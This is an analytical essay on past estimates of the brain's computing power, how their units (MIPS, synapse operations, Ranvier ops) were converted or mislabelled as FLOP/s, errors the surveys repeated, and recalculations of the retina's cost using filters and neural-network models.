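The MIPS forecasts failed because processors stopped improving at the pace of the 1990s. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) rates personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, and describes computing power as doubling every year. At that rate they would have reached 100 million MIPS by about 2017, well within the forecast of "before 2030". The increase from 100 MIPS in 1997 to the Ryzen chip's range in 2025 works out to one doubling every 2.2 to 2.6 years. If that pace continues, desktop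 processors will reach 100 million MIPS in the 2040s.

Kurzweil's forecast was too early in either unit. If computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen months, the pace he later reported, $1,000 would buy 10^16 FLOP/s around 2035.

Bostrom extrapolated only supercomputers, and expected them to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts were correct when measured in FLOP/s, with IBM's Summit passing 10^17 in 2018. His second range was slightly later than his assumptions implied. Growing from 1.5 × 10^12 to 10^17 takes sixteen doublings, which would end in about 2014 if each took 12 months, or 2022 if each took 18.

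### How Moravec's 1988 forecast became a FLOP/s forecast

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used Moravec's *Mind Children* as an early example of a failed prediction. He wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec predicts strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts", because supercomputers will then perform 10 trillion operations per second and the brain needs 10^13 "ops/sec". According to a footnote, computers reached this speed in 2008.

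The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) wrote in *Biological Anchors* that Moravec put the brain at "10^13 FLOP/S" and compared this directly with a later estimate of 10^15. Moravec's figure was in instructions per second, and many instructions involve no floating-point arithmetic. Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue had made this change of unit easier, because its imaginary Moravec at one point discusses how many floating-point operations the retina performs.

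Alexander also repeated the 2008 date, which is several years too late if FLOP count as operations. The Register (2003) reported that three computers exceeded 10 trillion FLOP/s in November 2003, and that the fastest was Japan's Earth Simulator at 35.9 trillion. The Earth Simulator had led the TOP500 list since 2002.

It is also disputed whether Moravec predicted AI for 2010 at all. In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec may have updated his forecast by 1998, once the 1988 version looked less likely. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had probably misread Moravec, and quoted what seems to be the source. In it, Moravec forecast only hardware. If the trend continued, the 10 teraops for a humanlike computer would be available in a $10 million machine before 2010 and in a $1,000 one by 2030. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed to the book's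 phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Both quotations come from the 1988 book, so Christiano's reading is better supported.

### Fast enough, but for which program?

In 2005, Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s and came close to 10^14 instructions per second, but nobody had human-level AI. This doesn't show that Moravec's figure was too low, because he had estimated what an ideal program would need, and no one had written that program. He had also predicted that owners of such expensive machines would use them for physics rather than AI.

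Moravec thought AI would arrive with cheap hardware because research takes a lot of trial and error. He illustrated this for Hanson with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers, each with an ordinary computer, wait 20 years for machines of 100 million MIPS. Ten researchers with supercomputers, on the same total budget, would have that speed after 14 years, but he doubted they could make enough attempts. He also accepted that if someone gave 100 teraops to a few researchers overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore".

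Training is one such bottleneck, but the early estimates covered only the speed at which a finished mind would run. Alexander, summarising a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, explains that modern AI systems need far more computing to train than to run. In that forecast, a system that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s could take 10^30 FLOP or more to train. A computer running at 10^16 FLOP/s would need 10^14 seconds, or about three million years, to perform 10^30 FLOP.

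Success in matching all human abilities would be more informative than failure. If a program succeeded while running at 10^12 operations per second, then 10^14 would be more than is needed, however the brain works. A failure at 10^14 could mean that the figure is too low, the program is bad or its training was too short, and the computer's speed can't show which.

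## Can the early figures be converted into FLOP per second?

Surveys have mostly converted old brain estimates to FLOP/s by keeping the number and renaming the unit, which assumes that one "calculation" or "operation" equals one FLOP. The alternative is to measure how many FLOP real computers perform for each old unit and multiply the estimate by that ratio. Only Moravec's estimate can be converted this way, because people rate computers in MIPS but not in synapse operations or Ranvier ops. Even then, the result can vary more than a hundredfold depending on the conversion method.

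### New names for old units

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that they had converted the units in their table of brain estimates into FLOPS "whenever possible". Of the thirteen entries that give a processing speed, four are in FLOPS, and the other nine are in MIPS or in operations, synaptic operations, bits or terabytes per second.

The table lists Kurzweil's 1999 estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second as 2 × 10^16 FLOPS, a conversion rate of one. This is defensible, since Kurzweil's calculation was an update of one connection, which takes a simple program one or two FLOP. The computer scientist Alan Dix made the same kind of estimate in 2005, multiplying 10 billion neurons by 10,000 synaptic operations per cycle and 100 cycles per second, but the table gives his result as 10^16 "synaptic ops/s". If Kurzweil's connection updates can be converted to FLOP one for one, so can Dix's synaptic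 operations. The most likely reason for the different treatment is that "calculations" sounds more like arithmetic.

Two more entries given in FLOPS come from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who counted proteins as processors, and the physicist Jack Tuszynski, who counted changes of state inside cells.

| Estimate | What the author counted | Unit in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Updates of connections | FLOPS |
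| Thagard, 2002 | Calculations by proteins | FLOPS |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | Changes of state in protein filaments | FLOPS |
| Dix, 2005 | Synaptic operations | Synaptic operations |
| Moravec | Instructions | MIPS |
| Merkle | Ranvier ops and analog adds | Operations |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Bits of signal | Operations |

Leaving Moravec's figures in MIPS and Merkle's in operations was safer than converting them to FLOP per second. But all the entries are in one column, headed "Computational demands", which encourages readers to compare them directly.

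Scaling Moravec's retina figure up by factors from 1,000 to a million gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. In the summary, Carlsmith lists this range in FLOP/s and notes the assumption that one calculation is about one FLOP.

### From 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS

AI Impacts reports that estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS. It reproduces Sandberg and Bostrom's table, but says that it has not reviewed the estimates and that some don't look credible even superficially. The estimates at the two ends of the range were not originally counts of floating-point operations.

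The only entry as low as 10^12 is the low end of Merkle's retina-based estimate. He multiplied 10^10 analog adds per second by 100, his lowest ratio of brain neurons to retinal neurons. An analog add is at least a kind of addition, so counting each as one FLOP is a reasonable guess.

The 10^28 comes from Tuszynski (2006), who was counting what might happen inside microtubules, the protein filaments that Paul Hughes had raised against Moravec in 1998. Microtubules are built from rings of paired protein units called dimers. Tuszynski's calculation, which he called a back-of-the-envelope one, goes as follows:

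- 4 positions of a dimer's protein tails × 4 electron states × 2 energy states = 32 states per dimer
- 13 dimers per ring × 1,250 rings = 16,250 dimers per microtubule
- about 100 kilobytes per microtubule, or 1 gigabyte per neuron
- 1 gigabyte × 10 billion neurons = 10^19 bytes in the brain
- 10^19 bytes × about a billion changes of state per second = 10^28 "flops"

In Tuszynski's estimate, a "flop" is one byte's worth of protein changing state, not the addition or multiplication of two numbers. Tuszynski already used the word "flops", so Sandberg and Bostrom had nothing to convert.

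The memory figure is also too high on his own assumptions. A dimer with 32 possible states can store five bits, so 16,250 dimers store about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. He may have counted 32 states as 32 bits, which gives 65 kilobytes and would round to 100. Correcting this narrows the range by only one of its sixteen orders of magnitude.

Energy is a larger problem. Sandberg calculates from the Landauer limit that 20 watts is enough to erase about 10^22 bits per second. At most about one in a million of Tuszynski's changes of state could therefore erase information, as ordinary computer arithmetic does. The rest would have to be reversible steps or random thermal motion.

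*structural estimates of human computation*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, overstates the range's authority by calling 10^13 to 10^28 FLOPS "the academic consensus". The top of that range is still Tuszynski's number.

### How many FLOP go with one MIPS?

Sandberg and Bostrom tried to measure a conversion rate. In an appendix on trends in computer hardware, they compared the MIPS ratings of computers with their best Linpack results, using data John McCallum collected on computer speeds and prices.

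Sandberg and Bostrom used logarithms to compare the machines by orders of magnitude. The correlation between the logarithm of MIPS and the logarithm of FLOP/s was 0.79, where 1 would mean that a machine's FLOP/s could be predicted exactly from its MIPS rating. One therefore accounts for about 62% (0.79 squared) of the variation in the other. Sandberg and Bostrom called this a fairly robust link. It is strong enough for drawing a trend through decades of computers, but an estimate for any single machine could be far off.

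In the best fit to the data, FLOP/s grew in proportion to MIPS^0.89, so a computer with ten times the MIPS of another would typically have 7.8 times the FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom wondered if the exponent was below 1 only because early computers needed one or more instructions for each numerical operation, while later ones could do several operations in one clock tick. They refitted the line for five-year periods between 1970 and 2000, and repeated each fit leaving out one machine at a time to see how much the result depended on single machines. The more reliable exponents were all close to 1. They rose between 1986 and 1995 but showed no convincing long-term trend.

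Price seemed to matter too. Expensive computers delivered fewer FLOP per instruction than cheap ones, and among the cheap ones the exponent was slightly above 1. However, few machines in the data had both ratings and a known price.

They recommended an exponent of 0.8 as "probably a safe assumption", which is lower than the overall fit and most of the reliable five-year fits. A low exponent was safe for forecasting when computers would be fast enough to emulate a brain, because it makes FLOP/s grow more slowly and so delays the forecast date. It is incautious for converting Moravec's brain estimate, because it makes the brain's requirement look smaller.

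They also found that the constant multiplying the power term varied by at least two orders of magnitude, so two computers with the same MIPS rating could differ a hundredfold in FLOP/s.

### Moravec's 100 million MIPS in FLOP/s

The appendix gives no direct formula for turning MIPS into FLOP/s, but one follows from its forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a dollar bought 1 MIPS in 2007, and that MIPS per dollar would grow tenfold every T years. They then calculated that P dollars would buy F MFLOPS after this many years:

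(T ÷ 0.8) × log10(F ÷ 2.3P^0.8)

The wait is zero when F equals 2.3P^0.8. Since P dollars bought P MIPS in 2007, the formula implies:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.8

For Moravec's brain estimate, the steps are:

- (10^8)^0.8 = 10^6.4, or about 2.5 million
- 2.3 × 2.5 million = 5.8 million MFLOPS
- 5.8 million MFLOPS = 5.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This estimate is about 17 times lower than the 10^14 FLOP/s that comes from treating each instruction as one FLOP. If machines with the same MIPS rating vary by a factor of ten in each direction, the result could be from 6 × 10^11 to 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

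For a number as large as 10^8, a small change in the exponent changes the result a lot. The fitted exponent of 0.89 gives 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. With the same constant and an exponent of 1, the result is 2.3 × 10^14, more than the one-for-one figure.

There is also a problem with using a formula of this kind to convert units at all. Someone converting miles to kilometres gets the same total by converting the whole journey or by converting each stage and adding up. That doesn't work with an exponent of 0.8. Moravec started from 1,000 MIPS for the retina and multiplied by 100,000, and the answer depends on whether the conversion comes before or after the multiplication:

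| What is converted | MIPS | FLOP/s by the formula | Multiplied by | Brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole brain | 100 million | 5.8 × 10^12 | 1 | 5.8 × 10^12 |
| The retina | 1,000 | 5.8 × 10^8 | 100,000 | 5.8 × 10^13 |
| One neuron | 0.001 | 9,200 | 10^11 | 9.2 × 10^14 |

The results differ by a factor of 160, although Moravec's estimate is the same in each row. The formula describes how large computers tended to differ from small ones. A brain estimate doesn't correspond to any particular size of computer, so there is no basis for choosing one row over another.

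The first row also extrapolates well beyond the data. The MIPS figures were for single off-the-shelf systems, and at 1 MIPS per dollar, 100 million MIPS would have cost $100 million. The Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos cost about that much and reached about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, more than a hundred times what the formula gives for that price. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that Roadrunner appeared to break the earlier trend.

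### What newer computers do to the ratio

The five-year fits end in 2000. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the exponent could rise above 1 if designers concentrated on numerical performance, and gave graphics cards as an example. The machines that later passed Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures show how far the ratio has moved:

| Computer | Instructions per second | FLOP/s | FLOP per instruction | FLOP/s by the formula |
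|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 3 × 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 0.4 | 3.5 × 10^11 |
| Blue Gene/L, 2005 | 9.2 × 10^13 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 3 | 5.4 × 10^12 |
| K computer, 2011 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1.05 × 10^16 | 7.5 | 4.8 × 10^13 |
| RTX 5080 graphics card, 2025 | 9 × 10^11 | 5.6 × 10^13 (peak) | 64 | 1.3 × 10^11 |

The instruction rates are rough estimates, and the supercomputers' FLOP/s figures are Linpack results.

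The ratio has grown greatly, even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of two or three. Blue Gene/L is the most useful comparison because its instruction rate was close to Moravec's figure for the brain. It delivered about 50 times the FLOP/s that the formula predicts. The graphics card delivers about 400 times the FLOP/s that the formula predicts, since each of its instructions can multiply and add 32 pairs of numbers.

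At these ratios, Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the brain could correspond to 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s on a machine like ASCI Red, or to 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s on graphics cards. The result depends on the year of the computer even though the estimate hasn't changed, so the conversion can't provide information about the brain.

A ratio between machine ratings can be used to estimate a computer's Linpack score from its MIPS rating, but people usually want to know how many FLOP a task takes. Moravec based his figure on the number of instructions that vision programs need, and a program can find edges using only whole numbers. Such a program would perform no FLOP, however well its computer did on Linpack. To find out how many FLOP the task takes, we would have to count the floating-point operations in the program itself.

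### Synapse operations need a model first

The closest computer measure to synapse operations per second is TEPS (traversed edges per second), which counts how many links in a network a computer can follow each second. AI Impacts treats an impulse arriving at a synapse as the brain following one link, so it can convert the brain's TEPS to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in computers. Across eight supercomputers, it found a median of 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP per link. Applying this ratio to its estimate of the brain's TEPS gives 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

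AI Impacts added that it had not investigated whether the ratio would be similar in brains, and there is little reason to think it would be. The figure of 530 reflects how engineers divided their budgets between arithmetic and communication. If they had fitted the same machines with twice as many arithmetic units, the ratio would have doubled, and so would the estimate of the brain's FLOP per second. The networks also differ, since each point in the TEPS benchmark has an average of 32 links, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400.

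The LessWrong post also uses a ratio taken from a machine. It estimates that the brain performs 1.7 × 10^24 logical operations per second and divides this by 200,000, roughly the number of transistor operations that Nvidia's V100 graphics processor uses for each FLOP if every transistor is counted as operating once per clock tick. The result is 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This assumes that the brain would need about as many logical operations per FLOP as the V100 does, but a brain doesn't build floating-point arithmetic out of logic gates, so it has no number of logical operations per FLOP.

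What a synapse operation costs in FLOP depends on what the synapse computes, and on how much of that a program has to reproduce. Merkle's 10^16 synapse operations per second could become any of these:

| What the program reproduces | FLOP per synapse operation | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One addition to the receiving neuron's voltage | 1 | 10^16 |
| The rise and fall of the synapse's effect, as Sarpeshkar costed it | 40 | 4 × 10^17 |
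| Carlsmith's higher allowance, with room for other details | 100 | 10^18 |
| Complicated interactions in the dendrites, as Kurzweil costed them in 2005 | 1,000 | 10^19 |

Choosing between these rows depends on questions in neuroscience that experts disagree about. Two experts Carlsmith consulted thought a program could summarise the rise and fall of a synapse's effect fairly easily, or leave it out. Another thought it an open question whether the brain makes complex use of the randomness in synapses, which often fail to release their chemical when an impulse arrives. Simulations that update every synapse at every time step have no fixed number of operations per event.

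Ranvier ops are even harder to convert because they measure the movement of signals, not arithmetic. One Ranvier op is an impulse moving about a millimetre along a nerve fibre. A program can treat the fibre as a wire and record when the impulse will reach the other end. This takes the same amount of computation whether the fibre is one millimetre long or a hundred, so the FLOP per Ranvier op can be close to zero. A more detailed program divides the fibre into short compartments and calculates the voltage in each. Sandberg and Bostrom allow about 1,000 FLOP per millisecond for a compartment, and the program has to do these calculations even when no impulse passes. Merkle's 2 × 10^15 Ranvier ops per second could therefore require almost no computation or far more than 10^15 FLOP/s.

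Merkle's units can't be converted into FLOP per second by arithmetic alone, because they measure the brain's activity rather than the operations a computer would need to perform to replace it.

Counting small physical events also tends to give very large numbers, even for computers. The V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith points out that simulating its individual transistors would take many more. A commenter on AI Impacts' page made a similar point about the Z80, a simple processor that ran at 3.5 MHz. A modest chip from the early 2000s can emulate a Z80 perfectly, while emulating three large molecules and a couple of thousand surrounding ones takes a powerful computer. The molecules take more computing power to emulate because they are harder to imitate in detail, not because they do more useful computation, and the same is true of Tuszynski's microtubules.

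### How Carlsmith used FLOP/s without converting

Carlsmith put a group of earlier estimates between 10^12 and 10^17 while acknowledging that their basic units differ. In a note to that sentence, he wrote that he had not investigated how the units compare with FLOP/s, and referred readers to Sandberg and Bostrom's page on MIPS. One of the estimates, by Robert Freitas, reached 10^12 FLOP/s by dividing a count of bits by 64.

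Carlsmith's main estimates don't need these conversions, because they assign a number of FLOP directly to each impulse at a synapse. That number is an explicit assumption about a computer model, so a reader who thinks synapses are more complicated can replace 1 FLOP with 100 and recalculate the estimate.

He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast advanced AI. He chose FLOP/s mainly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra was working on a forecast that took brain estimates in FLOP/s as inputs. He assumed that a computer performing enough FLOP/s could do the brain's tasks, whether or not the brain itself performs anything like a FLOP.

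FLOP/s therefore measures the computer that would replace the brain, like the bricks in Carlsmith's bridge analogy. The estimates also assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith therefore warned against using the estimates to decide whether a particular machine could match a person.

### Errors that the surveys passed on

Renaming units is easier to forgive when the numbers are right, but several of the numbers in these surveys are wrong too.

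| Estimate | Figure in a survey | Figure in the source or from the stated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, one neuron | 1,000 MIPS | 0.001 MIPS |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^14 per second | 10^13 per second |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^28 "flops" |
| Seitz, undated | 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second | at least 2 × 10^16 |
| Detailed model of every neuron | 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s | probably 1.2 × 10^21 |
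| Network of simplified neurons | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^19 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's table describes Moravec's method as producing "1,000 MIPS neurons", but Moravec's total allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. His 1,000 MIPS estimate was for the entire retina. If every neuron ran at 1,000 MIPS, the brain would need 10^14 MIPS, a million times the total in the table's next column.

That entry also lists Moravec's publications from 1988, 1998 and 1999 under a single figure, 10^8 MIPS. Carlsmith, who drew on the table for his review, gives the 1988 estimate as 10^14 calculations per second. According to Moravec, the figure in *Mind Children* was 10^13, and the higher one dates from the late 1990s. The mistake hides the tenfold increase that came from his larger scaling factor.

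Sandberg and Bostrom list Tuszynski's estimate as 10^28, while Carlsmith lists it as 10^21. Sandberg and Bostrom copied the number correctly. Tuszynski wrote "ten to the 28th flops per brain", and 10^19 bytes changing every nanosecond is 10^28 byte changes per second. But the figure has little to do with floating-point arithmetic.

The surveys also disagree about Thagard's estimate, which is 10^23 in the table and 10^21 in Carlsmith's review. The passage that Carlsmith quotes doesn't settle which is right, because it contains another error. Thagard multiplied a billion proteins by 100 billion neurons and got 10^17, but the product is 10^20. Sandberg and Bostrom repeat the 10^17.

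The entry for Seitz is based on at least 50 billion neurons, 20,000 "shared" synapses per neuron and 40 impulses per second. Multiplying these gives 4 × 10^16, or 2 × 10^16 if "shared" means each synapse belongs to two neurons. The table has 2 × 10^12, so the exponent is probably a misprint that makes one of the higher estimates look like one of the lowest.

Only the last entry in the table bases its total on a count of floating-point operations. It assumes 10^11 neurons, 10,000 compartments per neuron and 1,200 FLOPS per compartment, for a total of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS. But 1,200 looks like the number of operations needed to simulate a compartment for one millisecond, since Sandberg and Bostrom allow about 1,000 per millisecond elsewhere in the report. If so, the total is a thousand times too low. The memory figure beside it is too high. Fourteen bytes for each of 10^15 compartments is 1.12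 × 10^17 bits, but the table gives 1.12 × 10^28, as if someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice.

Carlsmith himself caught a mistake in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that simulating a network of simplified neurons takes 10^18 FLOP/s. Their inputs were 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per synapse and 1,000 time steps per second, which multiply to 10^19. AI Impacts repeats the 10^18 figure as one of the three estimates for the levels of detail that workshop participants had found most plausible.

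## What does the retina cost when its work is counted in FLOP?

We can recalculate Moravec's retina figure directly in FLOP, rather than converting it from instructions, by choosing a program that does the retina's job and counting its arithmetic operations. The result depends heavily on the program. A simple filter needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s for the whole retina, while a neural network that predicts the retina's nerve impulses may need 10^14 FLOP/s.

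### A simple filter

To imitate a ganglion cell that detects edges, a program can use a filter, which multiplies each nearby point of the image by a weight and adds up the products. The weights are positive in the middle and negative around it. If some of the points come from an earlier image, the filter can detect motion. With 100 inputs per cell, the sum is:

- 100 inputs × 2 FLOP = 200 FLOP per cell for each update
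- 200 FLOP × 1 million ganglion cells = 2 × 10^8 FLOP for each update
- 10 updates per second = 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s
- 100 updates per second = 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) put the same work at 10^9 instructions per second, with ten updates per second. At that rate, the filter takes 2 × 10^9 FLOP per second, twice Moravec's figure. At 100 updates per second it takes 2 × 10^10, so the estimate depends more on the update rate than on whether it counts instructions or FLOP. Merkle also assumed 100 updates per second, and his figure of 10^10 analog adds per second is half the FLOP count only because he counted one step per input instead of two.

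The figure of 100 inputs is also rough. A program that only has to subtract one average from another can compute both averages from running totals with a few additions, however large the areas are.

For some cells, a filter followed by a threshold or similar step predicts the real responses well. Carlsmith cites a 2016 talk by the neuroscientist Markus Meister, in which such a model's predictions for a natural-looking film had an 80% correlation with the cells' responses. The cells' own responses to repeated showings correlated at 85 to 90%, so a better model could have improved the predictions only slightly. Other cells are harder to predict. According to *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), modellers commonly use two layers of filters for still images, but moving scenes seem to need at least three.

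### Results that no one suspected

Moravec's estimate counts only the computation needed to detect edges and motion, but the retina's output turns out to contain other information too. Moravec assumed that it contained only edges and motion when he replied to Paul Hughes's objection about microtubules in the commentary by Hanson and others.

Gollisch and Meister (2010), in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, pointed out that the vertebrate retina has at least 50 types of cell. The horseshoe crab adapts to changing light and sharpens its image using only its layer of light detectors, so they asked what the other 49 types are for. Their answer was that each of the 15 or so types of ganglion cell in mammals may compute something specific about the scene. They described several examples:

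- Some cells stay silent when the whole image shifts, as it does when the eye moves, but fire when one patch moves differently from its background.
- Some fire strongly when a dark object approaches and only weakly when it moves sideways.
- Some report a new image by the timing of their impulses, with cells in dark regions firing early and cells in bright regions firing late.
- A sudden shift at the edge of the visual field can switch a cell from one kind of input to another.

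The studies they cite for these four date from 2003 to 2009, after Moravec's reply. Carlsmith adds that the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be and signal when an expected flash does not come. Later work added to the list. In *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features*, Roska and Meister (2014) counted 20 separate versions of the scene in the retina's output, and *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes a mouse cell type that uses colour.

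Computing twenty versions of the scene doesn't take twenty times the work, because the optic nerve has a million fibres no matter how many cell types share them. The circuits also reuse the same few steps. They filter a signal, discard whatever falls below a threshold (which takes about one FLOP), and add up the rest.

A simple network can also produce complicated behaviour. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* found that a ganglion cell responds to different features in different images, and that a small network with one layer of filters could account for this.

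Adapting to light should also take few FLOP. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), a three-variable model of it is about 80% right, and Meister expected the ordinary processing from light detectors to ganglion cells to account for most of the FLOP.

Seeing in very dim light may take more computation. People can detect a flash when the retina absorbs only a handful of photons. The tiny signal from one rod, a light detector that works at night, would be lost if the next cell simply added up the noisy signals of many rods. The retina therefore filters each rod's signal and applies a threshold before the addition, although this discards half to three quarters of the genuine single-photon signals. A program that does the same has to process each of roughly 100 million rods separately, so it can't start from Moravec's million-point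 image. If that takes ten FLOP per rod, running it at 100 updates per second requires 10^11 FLOP/s, five times as much as the simple filter at the same rate.

Moravec therefore left out some of the retina's work, but this doesn't support Hughes's objection. Meister said that networks of simple model neurons, which leave out what happens inside the cells, have predicted the retina's output well. Moravec's argument for ignoring those internal processes has held up better than his list of what the retina produces.

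### One model unit per cell

Stephen Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford, suggested how to build a model of the whole circuit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), he proposed roughly one filter and threshold for each cell, though one for every two or three might be enough. He put the number of cells between the light detectors and the ganglion cells at about 10 million. Baccus did not say how many inputs each unit needs, but with 100 inputs and 100 updates per second, the cost is:

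- 11 million units × 200 FLOP × 100 updates per second = 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s

The assumption of 100 inputs per cell is at least consistent with Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses in the retina, since 11 million cells with 100 inputs each would have 1.1 billion inputs. The FLOP/s total leaves out the light detectors, but only about 5 million of them matter in bright light. At ten FLOP each per update, they would add just 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s.

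### Networks that predict nerve impulses

Carlsmith based his own retina estimates on two models that require more computation. Both are neural networks trained on recordings from isolated animal retinas to predict how strongly each ganglion cell fires in response to natural images.

One is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Niru Maheswaranathan, Baccus and colleagues trained it on salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the recorded responses, when the retina's own reliability was 0.8. The input is a black-and-white film of 50 × 50 pixels, and the network looks at the last 40 steps of 10 milliseconds each. Baccus gave Open Philanthropy the cost of each step:

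| Layer | What the network computes | FLOP per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 filters of 15 × 15 pixels × 40 steps, at 36 × 36 positions | 187 million |
| 2 | 8 filters of 11 × 11 positions, covering all 8 results from layer 1, at 26 × 26 positions | 10.5 million |
| 3 | A weighted sum of layer 2 for each ganglion cell | 10,816 per cell |

At 100 steps per second, predicting one ganglion cell takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, as much as the simple filter needs for the entire retina. But all the cells share the first two layers, so each additional cell costs little. The total for a million cells depends on how many of them share a network:

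| Cells sharing one network | FLOP/s per cell | Retina, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 10, as in a typical experiment | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 676 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 2,500 | 9 × 10^6 | 9 × 10^12 |

Baccus could easily imagine sharing the network among 676 or 2,500 cells. Carlsmith used 2,500, which gave about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina, but wrote that he had no clear idea how to choose. With 2,500 cells per network, the retina needs 400 networks, which take in a million pixels altogether, the same number as in Moravec's image. An input with a pixel for each of the 5 million light detectors that work in bright light would require more FLOP/s, since most of the arithmetic is in the first layer.

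The other model is a recurrent network, which carries some information from each step to the next. Batty and colleagues trained it on primate retinas in 2017, and it captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. Carlsmith estimated that the network takes 10^5 FLOP for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. He was unsure how the required FLOP/s would grow with the number of cells, so he assigned a separate network to each cell and got 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina. This may be too high, because the cells in the study shared a network.

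| Model | FLOP per ganglion cell per update | Updates per second | Retina, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 200 | 10 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Simple filter, faster | 200 | 100 | 2 × 10^10 |
| One unit per cell | 2,200 | 100 | 2.2 × 10^11 |
| Convolutional network | 90,000 | 100 | 9 × 10^12 |
| Recurrent network | 106,000 | 1,200 | 1.3 × 10^14 |

The two neural networks use almost the same number of FLOP per update, but the recurrent network's total is more than ten times higher because it updates twelve times as often.

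### Carlsmith's totals for the brain

Carlsmith then scaled both results up to the whole brain in several ways:

| Basis | Scaling factor | From the convolutional network, FLOP/s | From the recurrent network, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
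| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

Most of these figures are higher than the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s he had estimated with the mechanistic method, but he took them as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than that. He didn't know what running such models for a whole retina would look like, and he was wary of relying on a few studies he hadn't examined in depth.

Carlsmith also suspected the networks did far more arithmetic than the retina's job requires. Their size reflected choices nobody had shown to be necessary. If Moravec's count for edges and motion was right, the retina's other functions would have to multiply the computation by 10,000 to 100,000 to match the networks, which Carlsmith found surprising. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts he consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate.

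Carlsmith also compared the convolutional network model of the retina with programs that recognise objects in photographs. One of these needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten 224 × 224-pixel colour images per second. The retina model needs twice as much for an image with a twentieth as many pixels, and it can't recognise objects. Part of the difference is again the update rate, since the retina model runs 100 times per second. It uses four to five times as many FLOP per pixel of each image as the object recogniser, which still suggests waste, but much less than the totals do.

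The networks could also be too small. Researchers had tested them on a narrow range of scenes, without colour or large changes in brightness. They had not checked whether the convolutional network reproduces how different cells fire together, which Baccus said most people in the field think is important. He also warned that a model could miss a tiger in the bushes and lose very little of its correlation score. More data may not solve this quickly. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky January 23 2020* (2020), Chichilnisky said that even his lab's 50 billion recorded impulses, from about 500,000 ganglion cells, might not be enough.

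Scaling up from the retina adds another uncertainty, because the rest of the brain is different. It has, for example, much more feedback. Baccus answered "maybe" when asked whether cortical neurons would take about as much computing to model as retinal ones. Meister was sympathetic to scaling up, but as a way to set an upper limit.

### Smaller networks

Newer models show that a network can be made much smaller and still keep some of its accuracy. In *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025) rebuilt the convolutional network and compared it with smaller networks containing units whose state changes continuously over time. They used recordings of 9, 14 and 27 salamander cells.

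| Network | Adjustable numbers (parameters) | Correlation with recorded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 40 steps of film | 227,000 to 422,000 | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| Convolutional, 20 steps of film | 191,000 to 386,000 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| Continuous-time networks, 40 steps | 47,000 to 60,000 | 0.47 to 0.57 |

The smaller networks were worse at predicting when a cell would fire but better at predicting how strongly, with a lower average error on all three sets of recordings. They also ran faster on the same graphics processor, but noise in the images reduced their accuracy more.

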